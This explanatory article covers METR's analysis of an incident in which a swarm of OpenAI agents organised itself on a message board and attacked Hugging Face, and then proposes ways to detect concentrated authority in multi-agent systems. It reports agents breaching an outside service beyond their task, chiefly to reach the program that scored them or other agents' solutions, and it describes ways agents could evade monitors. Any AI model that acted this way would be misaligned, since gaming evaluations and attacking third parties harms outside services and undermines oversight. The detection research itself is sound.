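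METR's counts of the signed messages each of the 19 agents sent show how concentrated signing was. CDA23 sent 90, or 21%. The sum of the squared shares is about 0.10, which gives 9.9 effective signers. A signature shows that an agent wanted others to trust its message, but doesn't show whether they followed it. Still, the agents had introduced signatures mainly for important commands, and no single agent sent most of the signed messages.

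### New coordinators and a sudden stop

By July 13, PHASEONE[big] was no longer the main coordinator. The change had begun on July 11, when agents made their first serious progress against Hugging Face. An agent called MARB051 dropped its earlier project, posted an alert and created a place on the board to organise the attack. That afternoon, JAN183411 made a technical breakthrough. It began assigning agents to different parts of the work, as did another agent, LILY. According to OpenAI, other agents held off when JAN183411 asked them to wait while it prepared its next step.

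PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments related to the attack, but the agents that took them on found nothing it could use, and it seemed to stop pursuing it. The attack, which was the group's largest project, grew out of a question from the founder rather than from PHASEONE[big]. On July 9, when the founder was about to hand over its work, it asked the board whether anyone had access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. Other agents took up the search, which PHASEONE[big] doesn't appear to have made a major priority. A count of assignments would miss how the project began.

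Many agents also joined the attack without an order. METR had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, from 8 to 9 a.m. on July 11, and list every apparent motive:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that scored them | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' records | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
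| A direct assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, assignments played no visible part in why three quarters of the agents joined. JAN183411 can't have caused this wave as leader of the attack, because its breakthrough came several hours later. MARB051's alert may have contributed, since an agent can respond to an alert without being assigned a task.

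At about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time. By early that morning, the runs of all eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack had ended. Activity on the board dropped sharply, which could mean the group fell apart without its leaders.

METR offers another explanation. So many agents stopped at once that an external process probably ended their runs, leaving fewer agents to post. The attack had also failed to produce useful information about the scoring. Policy Tensor guesses that OpenAI shut the group down, but according to OpenAI's timeline, the company noticed suspicious activity and began stopping the evaluation only on July 19. An automatic process could have ended the runs without anyone at the company knowing about the message board.

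A drop in the total number of messages could come from losing leaders or from losing workers. Suppose 500 agents post 1,000 messages an hour, most of them stop, and the remaining 200 post 400. Activity has fallen by 60%, but the agents still average two messages each. Comparing messages per agent would be a better test, ideally using only agents that were running both before and after the stop. CDA23's role on July 13 suggests that the group could find new coordinators within about a day. But CDA23 was organising a smaller group that had partly returned to different work, so this is a weaker test of whether coordinators can be replaced than giving a substitute the same job.

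### A tenth of the assignments, three tenths of the agents

PHASEONE[big] looks more or less powerful depending on what one counts.

| Measure | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of all assignments on July 9 | About 20% |
| Share over its active periods | About 10% |
| Share by July 11 | About 5% |
| Sampled agents that had received work downstream of it | 9 of 30 |

PHASEONE[big]'s share of assignments fell because it became less active and other large coordinators became more active during the attack. Even when its share was highest, other agents sent four fifths of assignments. If the largest share is *s*, the sum of the squared shares can't be more than *s*, so there are at least 1/*s* effective assigners. Assuming that no other agent sent more assignments than PHASEONE[big], there were at least 5 effective assigners on July 9 and at least 10 over its active periods. That assumption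 is less safe for July 11, when other coordinators rivaled it.

The last row of the table shows downstream reach, the share of agents that received work from a given agent, either directly or through others. If agent A assigns work to agent B, and B passes part of it to agent C, both B and C count toward A's reach.

An agent's reach can be much larger than its share of assignments. Suppose there are 50 agents besides agent X. X gives work to three of them, and each of those passes parts of it to four others. If no agent is counted twice, X's work reaches 15 of the 50 agents, or 30%. But X sent only three of those 15 assignments, and if other agents send 15 unrelated ones, X's share is 3 out of 30, or 10%. These made-up numbers give the same percentages as METR's estimates for PHASEONE[big], so the two estimates don't contradict each other.

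Reach also counts each agent only once, so ten assignments to the same agent increase X's share of assignments but add only one agent to its reach. An agent can be downstream of several coordinators, so the coordinators' reaches can add up to more than 100% and can't be used as shares in a Gini coefficient or an effective number of deciders. If one coordinator has a reach of 30%, another could still have a reach of 50%. METR doesn't give figures for the other coordinators.

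An agent can have a large reach without much authority because, as with chains of delegated votes, each agent along the way can change what it passes on. PHASEONE[big] might have asked for a report on a broad problem, while the agent three steps later worked on a detail that another agent had chosen. Starting early also increases an agent's reach. If every recipient passes work to two new agents, one assignment reaches 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 agents after being passed on four times, even if most of them have never heard of the agent that sent it. A fair baseline would be the reach of other agents that began handing out work at about the same time.

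Thirty agents is also a small sample. METR doesn't give a margin of error, but one can calculate it with the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

In the sample of 30 agents, 30% had received work downstream of PHASEONE[big], with a 95% interval of about 17% to 48%. If the sample represents all 1,200 agents, that is between about 200 and 575 agents. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in tracing who gave work to whom.

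It is also unclear how METR chose the sample. The report describes 30 randomly sampled agents, of which nine were downstream, but a diagram caption in METR's web version refers to 30 "randomly selected downstream agents". If METR had sampled only downstream agents, the count would have been 30, not nine. The diagram may show a different sample, or the caption may be badly worded.

### How METR identified assignments

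METR classified messages in two ways, and both can misjudge what counts as an assignment. The first used text patterns to recognise the labels at the start of agents' messages. It grouped labels such as ASSIGN, CLAIM, TAKE, HOLD and VETO into a category called coordination, which contained 3,810 messages from July 7 to 13. Within this category, the pattern for assignments also matches messages in which agents claimed a task for themselves, so it doesn't separate orders from volunteering. The method can also miss orders. It would classify one of PHASEONE[big]'s assignments during the attack as sharing information, because the message begins with the label for a reply.

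In the second method, GPT-5.6 Sol read each section of the agents' transcripts and picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. It used the surrounding text to classify them as assignments, questions, files and so on. This can identify an order whatever its label, but the limit of five written messages per section could leave out many of a busy coordinator's assignments. The method also produced about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, far more than the board contained. METR thinks this is mainly because the method counted messages that agents tried and failed to post.

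METR warns that the estimates of PHASEONE[big]'s share compare numbers from two different ways of classifying assignments. Suppose one agent made 300 of 6,000 assignments under a broad definition, and 100 of 2,000 under a narrow one. Its share is 5% under either definition, but dividing the broad count of 300 by the narrow total of 2,000 gives 15%. If the mismatch stayed about the same from day to day, the fall from 20% to 5% would still be informative, although neither figure would be accurate.

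Missing data is probably a smaller problem. METR estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, though agents also used other channels. METR's researchers had more trouble understanding the data. They at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a project phase, and realised only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. By then, they had enough transcripts to trace nearly any message to the agent that wrote it.

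The researchers also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they sometimes took a while to notice those agents' errors. METR is concerned that the summaries these agents wrote may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated OpenAI's agents were. METR also had its AI agents search every transcript for team structures, but didn't have time to read and use much of the resulting analysis. The numbers on hierarchy are therefore less reliable than the basic sequence of events.

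### One leader or several?

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes a "sprawling hierarchy" in which a "new boss" assigned jobs across the swarm. Policy Tensor writes that PHASEONE[big] led the swarm from the moment it proposed a division of labour, and calls the result a "Big Man polity", after anthropologists' term for a leader with a personal following instead of an official position.

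Some evidence supports this interpretation for July 9 and 10. PHASEONE[big] sent about a fifth of all assignments at first, revived a stalled project and appointed agents that recruited others. From the evening of July 9 until the attack, the three goals to which it assigned agents accounted for most of the board's activity. But METR notes that many agents were already working towards these goals. PHASEONE[big] may have directed that work, or it may mostly have organised what the others would have done anyway.

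The attack is harder to explain with a single leader. PHASEONE[big] didn't start it and wasn't its main coordinator, yet over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began took part. PHASEONE[big]'s share of assignments was also falling as the group's largest project grew. The numbers fit a group with one leading coordinator for about two days and several others afterward better than a group with one agent in charge throughout.

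OpenAI calls the group a "complex and amorphous collective" and says it was not perfectly coherent. That description fits the ignored requests to pause and the changes of coordinator, but it understates how organised parts of the group were. Some agents spent days running projects with named owners, recruiters and volunteers.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, proposes a third interpretation, in which the agents formed a tribe held together by shared norms and institutions. It has the advantage of explaining how coordination could continue when the coordinators changed. Agents that arrived after July 13 adopted the signatures that earlier agents had introduced. But the norms were weaker than the comparison to a tribe suggests, because agents sometimes overrode a HOLD or left too little time for a veto.

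The agents' training may explain some of their obedience. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had trained the main model for persistence and "multiagent collaboration", among other things. Even if, as Policy Tensor argues, nobody had trained the agents to accept a self-appointed leader, an agent that has learned to carry out delegated work could treat any message that looks like an assignment as an instruction. In that case, PHASEONE[big]'s authority would have come partly from the form of its messages rather than from what the other agents believed about it.

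One could test this by sending the same assignment under a known coordinator's name and under an unfamiliar one, and comparing how often agents accept it. The accidental impersonation on July 13 somewhat resembled this test, in that a message under the wrong name triggered an action, but nobody knows whether the same message would have done so under the right name. Outside researchers can't currently rerun the original events with one assignment changed, because OpenAI has deactivated the main model and restricted access to it.

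METR collected ratings that come closer to measuring effective authority than the number of assignments does. Whenever an agent read and reacted to a message, GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 5 how much the agent changed what it was doing. METR then squared the ratings and found that a small share of messages accounted for much of the total. Squaring exaggerates this concentration. If four readings are rated 5, 1, 1 and 1, the first accounts for 63% of the total before squaring (5/8) and 89% after (25/28).

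The message that METR's measure ranked highest was a bundle of code that other agents could use, not an order. An agent that shares a useful tool can change what hundreds of others do without assigning them tasks. METR published this concentration by message, not by agent. Adding up the unsquared ratings by author would show whether PHASEONE[big] changed other agents' behaviour more than the agents that wrote the code did.

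## Detecting concentration in a running system

METR determined which of OpenAI's agents had coordinated the others only after the events, using the records the agents left. To detect a dominant agent in a running system, developers have to choose measures in advance, and different common measures can identify different agents in the same team as dominant.

### One team, four measures

In a hypothetical team of five agents, orchestrator O assigns work to A, B and C, which send their results to a checker, K. O reads only K's report before accepting or rejecting the answer. O has all the formal voting power because no other agent has a vote.

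In the directed message graph, K lies on the shortest route from each worker to O (3 pairs) and to each other worker (6 pairs), so its betweenness is 9. O also scores 9, because it lies on the same 6 routes between workers and on the 3 routes from K to the workers. There are three shortest routes from O to K, each through a different worker, so each worker scores 1/3.

An investigator then replays 100 recorded decisions, changing one thing at a time (the numbers are illustrative). Reversing K's report changes 88 decisions. Replacing O with another agent for the final choice changes 7. Altering the output of any one of the three workers changes 12. The total is 88 + 7 + 3 × 12 = 131 changes, so K's share of influence is 88/131, or 67%.

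| Measure | O | K | Each worker | Effective deciders | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal voting power | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | Who has the right to decide? |
| Assignments sent | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | Who hands out the work? |
| Betweenness | 47% | 47% | 2% | 2.2 | Whom do messages pass through? |
| Decisions changed in replay | 5% | 67% | 9% | 2.1 | Whose output changes the answer? |

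These results are all correct. O has the only vote, but it nearly always follows K, and so does its substitute. Betweenness and replay give almost the same effective number of deciders, so a monitor that tracked only this number would not show that K has far more influence than O.

The replay result depends on what the investigator changes. Reversing O's final decision would change all 100 outcomes, but this would only confirm that O has the vote. Replacing O tests whether its own judgement matters. The investigator should also replace K with a substitute that receives the same worker outputs. If the substitute writes nearly the same reports, the checking role is powerful whoever holds it. If its reports differ, K's own judgement is settling the decisions. These replays don't test O's control over who does what. Testing that would require changing an assignment and rerunning everything after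 it.

Suppose 5 of 100 decisions also change when the system is rerun with nothing altered. As a rough correction, subtracting 5 from every count leaves 83 for K, 2 for O and 7 for each worker. K's share rises to 78%, and the effective number of deciders falls from 2.1 to 1.6.

### A detection procedure

The procedure below applies measures that need little compute to every agent and uses replay on only a few. Researchers have tested some of its parts separately, but not the whole sequence.

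1. Record which agent has the right to choose tasks, assign work, control information, accept answers and stop the run.
2. Build separate graphs for messages, assignments and dependence (whose work relies on whose).
3. Compute each agent's share of each activity over successive periods.
4. Compare those shares with what chance would produce under the same rules.
5. Replay decisions involving the agents that stand out, plus a random sample of other decisions.
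6. Report the gap between authorised and measured authority.

The documentation may not be enough for the first step. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* studied AITRAP, a platform where 22 AI agents earn credits for building on one another's reasoning. The software's reward rates changed on October 21, 2026, but the rules page still listed the old ones on October 26. An advertised bonus also had a condition that the announcement didn't mention. When someone continued an agent's contribution, the agent got the bonus only if a third party then built on that continuation. None of the 301 contributions that failed this condition earned the bonus, while 36 of the 53 that met it did. The other 17 remain unexplained, even though one of the study's two authors created the platform. A record of decision rights should therefore come from the code and from tests of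 what each agent can do.

If several agents vote, a voting power index can supply the authorised shares. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to the Deegan-Packel power index. The Deegan-Packel index considers every winning group that would lose if any one member left, treats these groups as equally likely and divides each group's power equally among its members. It gives 3.7 effective deciders for a panel with a two-vote orchestrator, three one-vote workers and a quota of three, while the Banzhaf index gives 3.0. A monitor should therefore use the same index throughout, because switching between them could be mistaken for a shift in power.

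Separate graphs are useful because an agent can be prominent in one and absent from another. K sends no assignments, so it would not appear as a source in the assignment graph, but every final decision depends on its report. An agent like K is a good candidate for replay.

Tracking a single share over time can also mislead. On AITRAP, the four most active agents' share of activity scores fell from 97.2% to 49.4% in six days, but the top ten still had at least 92%. The agents ranked fifth to tenth had therefore gone from less than 3% to more than 42%, while the other twelve remained marginal. AITRAP changed its tax and reward rules during the same week, so it is unclear which change, if any, spread the activity.

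For the final step, a simple measure of the gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between each agent's authorised and measured shares:

gap = ½ Σᵢ |authorised shareᵢ − measured shareᵢ|

In the invented team, O has all the authority to decide but only 5% of the measured influence. The other agents have the remaining 95%, so the gap between authorised and measured shares is 95 percentage points.

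The report should also include the raw counts. If reversing K's reports changed only 8 decisions in 100, and reversing those of each of the other four agents changed 1, K's share would still be 67%, but no agent in that team would have much influence over the outcome.

### Shuffling the log

A chance baseline made by shuffling a real log preserves more of the system's structure than one made by assigning events at random. Riedl (2025) used shuffling in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* to test whether groups of agents coordinate or only appear to.

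In the main experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They exchanged no messages and didn't know how many others were playing. If all ten react to the feedback in the same way, the total swings between too high and too low, so the agents have to behave differently to succeed. Riedl ran 200 groups with basic instructions, 200 in which each agent had a persona, and 200 in which agents with personas also had to think about what the others might do.

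One of the tests compares how well the group's error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

*V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive *S* means the group's error contains information about the future that the separate guesses, added together, do not.

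Riedl then compared the real result with those from at least 200 shuffled versions of the log. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round. This keeps each round's ten numbers and their total but removes the record of who guessed what, so any effect of stable roles should disappear. The other shuffle rearranges the data over time. Riedl describes it in the main text as breaking the alignment between agents, but in the appendix as moving blocks of rounds for all agents together, which keeps agents in the same round aligned. Anyone using the method has to choose between these two versions, because they test different things.

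Relying on one baseline is risky because changing it can reverse the result. In one analysis, Riedl sorted guesses into three levels and looked for pairs of agents whose guesses predicted their next moves better together than separately. When steady trends over time were removed, the groups with basic instructions and those with personas passed the test, but the groups told to think about others did not. When the baseline was instead a simple program that always guesses the midpoint of the remaining range, only the groups told to think about others passed.

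The test using *S* also gives weak evidence about a single system. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. The evidence became strong only when Riedl combined hundreds of groups, but a developer usually has only one group to test.

The shuffles Riedl uses to test for coordination and stable roles can be adapted to test for concentrated authority. Suppose four agents with equal permissions work for ten rounds, and one of them sends the most assignments in seven. Randomly swapping the agents' names within each round keeps each round as unequal as it was and removes only the tendency for the same agent to lead. In the shuffled logs, a given agent would lead at least seven rounds about 0.35% of the time, and any of the four would do so about 1.4% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain this agent's repeated lead. The swap makes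 sense only among agents with the same permissions, because swapping O's name with a worker's would only show that O's job is to assign work.

The second adaptation tests whether one agent's decisions correlate with another's reports. Suppose K recommends acceptance 90% of the time, O accepts 90% of the time, and they agree in 98 of 100 cases. If K's reports were shuffled among the cases, the two would still agree in about 82, because both usually favor acceptance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The 16 additional agreements are evidence of a connection. As with the area chair and the program chair, agreement alone doesn't prove that O follows K, so some decisions still need to be replayed with K's report reversed.

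### Looking for "intelligence cores"

Researchers at Google DeepMind want to apply this kind of monitoring to whole markets of agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely perform, might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents with complementary skills. There might be no clear moment when such a system arrives, and tests of individual agents could miss it.

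One proposal is to monitor interactions, resources and information flows to find critical agents and concentrations of power. It also includes searching the interaction graph for "intelligence cores", stable groups of agents connected by high-bandwidth links, and watching for sudden jumps in what the group can do. The search for powerful agents could start with methods for finding power in human social networks, then take into account each agent's tools and resources.

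Bandwidth is a questionable guide to authority, however. Suppose each worker in the invented team sends K a 5,000-token draft, and K sends O a 50-token verdict. The link from K to O then carries about 0.3% of the tokens that K sends and receives, yet reversing K's verdict changes 88 decisions in 100. A search for high-bandwidth groups would find K and the workers but might leave out O, the agent with the vote. The search could still help detect a new collective capability, which is its main purpose. But finding a highly capable core doesn't necessarily show which of its members decides, so one would have to apply the replay test inside it.

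The paper contains no experiments, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are "yet to be fully developed in practice".

### Separating powers among agents

Monitoring can reveal concentrated authority, but designers can also try to prevent it. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, argues that frameworks such as AutoGen separate agents' roles only through prompts, so nothing in the software stops one agent from planning a task, carrying it out and judging the result. Ruan calls this a logic monopoly and proposes three separate branches to remedy it. Legislation sets the task and its limits, execution does the work, and adjudication checks the result before release. Smart contracts, blockchain programs that enforce terms automatically, keep the branches apart.

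The criticism of prompts is sound, because telling an agent not to approve its own work is a weaker safeguard than denying it permission to. But dividing formal powers among agents does not necessarily divide their actual influence. In the invented team, authority has concentrated in K even though K is an independent checker. Giving K a formal right to reject answers would make the rules more accurate without reducing its influence.

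Ruan illustrates the design with a hypothetical case of settling payments between countries. Ruan labels the case's 81% reduction in processing time a design-level target, so it is not a measurement. Ruan also concedes that the thresholds for market concentration lack an analytical basis, and that coalitions could get around limits on individual enterprises.

A follow-up, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, adds two measures that are closer to detection. The first limits how unequally agents share tasks, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI):

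fairness = 1000 × (1 − (HHI − HHI(min))/(HHI(max) − HHI(min)))

The score must be at least 600, which limits any one agent in a large group to about 63% of the tasks. In the invented team, A, B and C could do equal amounts of work and earn a perfect 1,000 even if K settled most of the decisions.

The second measure is meant to detect agents that vote as a bloc. Each agent ranks all the proposals, and the system compares rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of proposals that two agents put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1. With few proposals, the measure can easily raise false alarms. Five proposals have only 120 possible rankings, so if 100 agents ranked them at random, about 41 of the 4,950 pairs of agents would match exactly. Copies of one model would match far more often, even without colluding. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge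 that small blocs, or blocs that coordinate only on important votes, could escape detection.

Their design also puts some agents in a position like K's. Four "clerk" agents can't vote, but one briefs the voters on the evidence, another runs the discussion and a third turns the result into a contract. Ruan and Zhang treat all four as trusted and leave the possibility of a compromised clerk to future work. An investigator using the procedure above would want to replay votes with a different briefing.

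| Part | Source | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Riedl | 600 groups in one guessing game, plus repeats with other models. Measured coordination, not authority |
| Replay of single messages | Chen, Sun and colleagues | Maths problems. Rankings became unreliable in long chains of agents |
| Finding intelligence cores | Tomašev and colleagues | None reported |
| Three separate branches | Ruan | An imaginary case with target figures |
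| Task limits and bloc detection | Ruan and Zhang | None reported. Pilots with five agents checked whether the planned experiment was feasible |

### Copies, shared files and evasion

Counting by name fails when agents restart or multiply. If an agent with 30% of all assignments restarts twice and uses a new name each time, the log may show three agents with 10% each. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, a cryptographic identity tied to its legal owner. Ruan and Zhang have a similar rule. This would help establish who is responsible, but counting by owner doesn't suit every question. It would combine one company's ten agents even if they judge independently, and it would count copies of the same model separately if different companies ran them.

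It is better to record the individual run, the model with its instructions and memory, and the owner, then calculate shares for each. On AITRAP, merging some of the agents' accounts raises the top four's share from 49.4% to 56.7%. To decide whether to treat two copies as one decider, an investigator can give them the same material and see how often they reach the same decision. For a restarted agent, the main question is whether it inherited its predecessor's notes and role.

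To capture influence through shared files, the graph also needs a node for each version of a file, with an arrow from the agent that wrote it and arrows to the agents that read it. Suppose K never messages the workers but edits a checklist that they read before starting. In a graph of messages alone, K only receives the workers' results. Adding the checklist shows that K also influences how they produce those results. Rerunning the task with the previous version of the checklist would show how large that influence is. This works only if the log keeps old versions, so Tomašev and colleagues want logs to include the state of the environment as well as prompts and tool calls.

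A dependence graph will still miss some influence. In one of their examples, an agent fills a shared database with redundant entries, making it harder for other agents to find what they need. No agent relies on those entries, so the graph would have no arrows from them. To detect their effect, one would have to remove the entries and run the searches again.

Agents may also learn to stay just below a known threshold. If the monitor flags any agent that sends 30% of assignments, an agent could send 20% itself and route another 20% through a helper. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to use tactics like this, and recommend metrics that change over time and that agents can't see, as in financial audits. Outsiders can't easily check whether a hidden rule is reasonable, but independent auditors could have access to it.

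Random replays depend less on secrecy. If the monitor replays a random 5% of decisions, an agent that secretly steers 60 decisions has a 95% chance of having at least one of them replayed (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), even if it knows the rate. One changed outcome could still be noise, so it would be a reason to replay more of that agent's decisions before drawing a conclusion.

### False alarms and the cost of replay

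A monitor that checks many agents will raise many false alarms. Suppose it makes 1,000 checks, ten of which involve an agent with real unauthorised authority. It catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20. Only 8 of its 28 alarms, or 29%, are correct. Operators should therefore run further tests after an alarm before they shut anything down. Tomašev and colleagues suggest graduated responses, such as limiting how fast particular agents can act before pausing all non-essential activity.

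An arrangement may work well even if the alarm about it is correct. K might be catching errors that O would miss. The developer could keep the arrangement, record K's authority in the rules and have people review K's reports as well as O's decisions. Or the developer could let O read the workers' results directly, then repeat the replays. If reversing K's report now changed 40 decisions instead of 88, O would be using more of its own judgement. The developer should also compare the team's accuracy before and after the change, because O's judgement may be worse than K's.

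Replay takes a lot of computation when it means running every possible team, but testing one agent often requires only the steps after its output. A full run of the invented team has six steps: O assigns, three workers work, K reports and O decides. Testing all five agents with full reruns would take 30 steps per decision. But after a change to K's report, only O's decision has to run again. Replacing O for the final decision also takes one step, and changing a worker's output takes two, K's report and O's decision. The total is 8 steps instead of 30. Reruns with nothing changed have to start from the same points as the tests they are compared with, because more steps leave more room for random variation.

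Large influence also takes few replays to detect. If reversing K's report changed 18 of 20 decisions, the 95% interval would run from about 70% to 97%, which is enough to conclude that O usually follows K. Measuring small influence is much harder, since distinguishing O's 7% from a noise level of 5% would take about 2,200 replays of each kind. A developer looking for a dominant agent has little reason to run that many.
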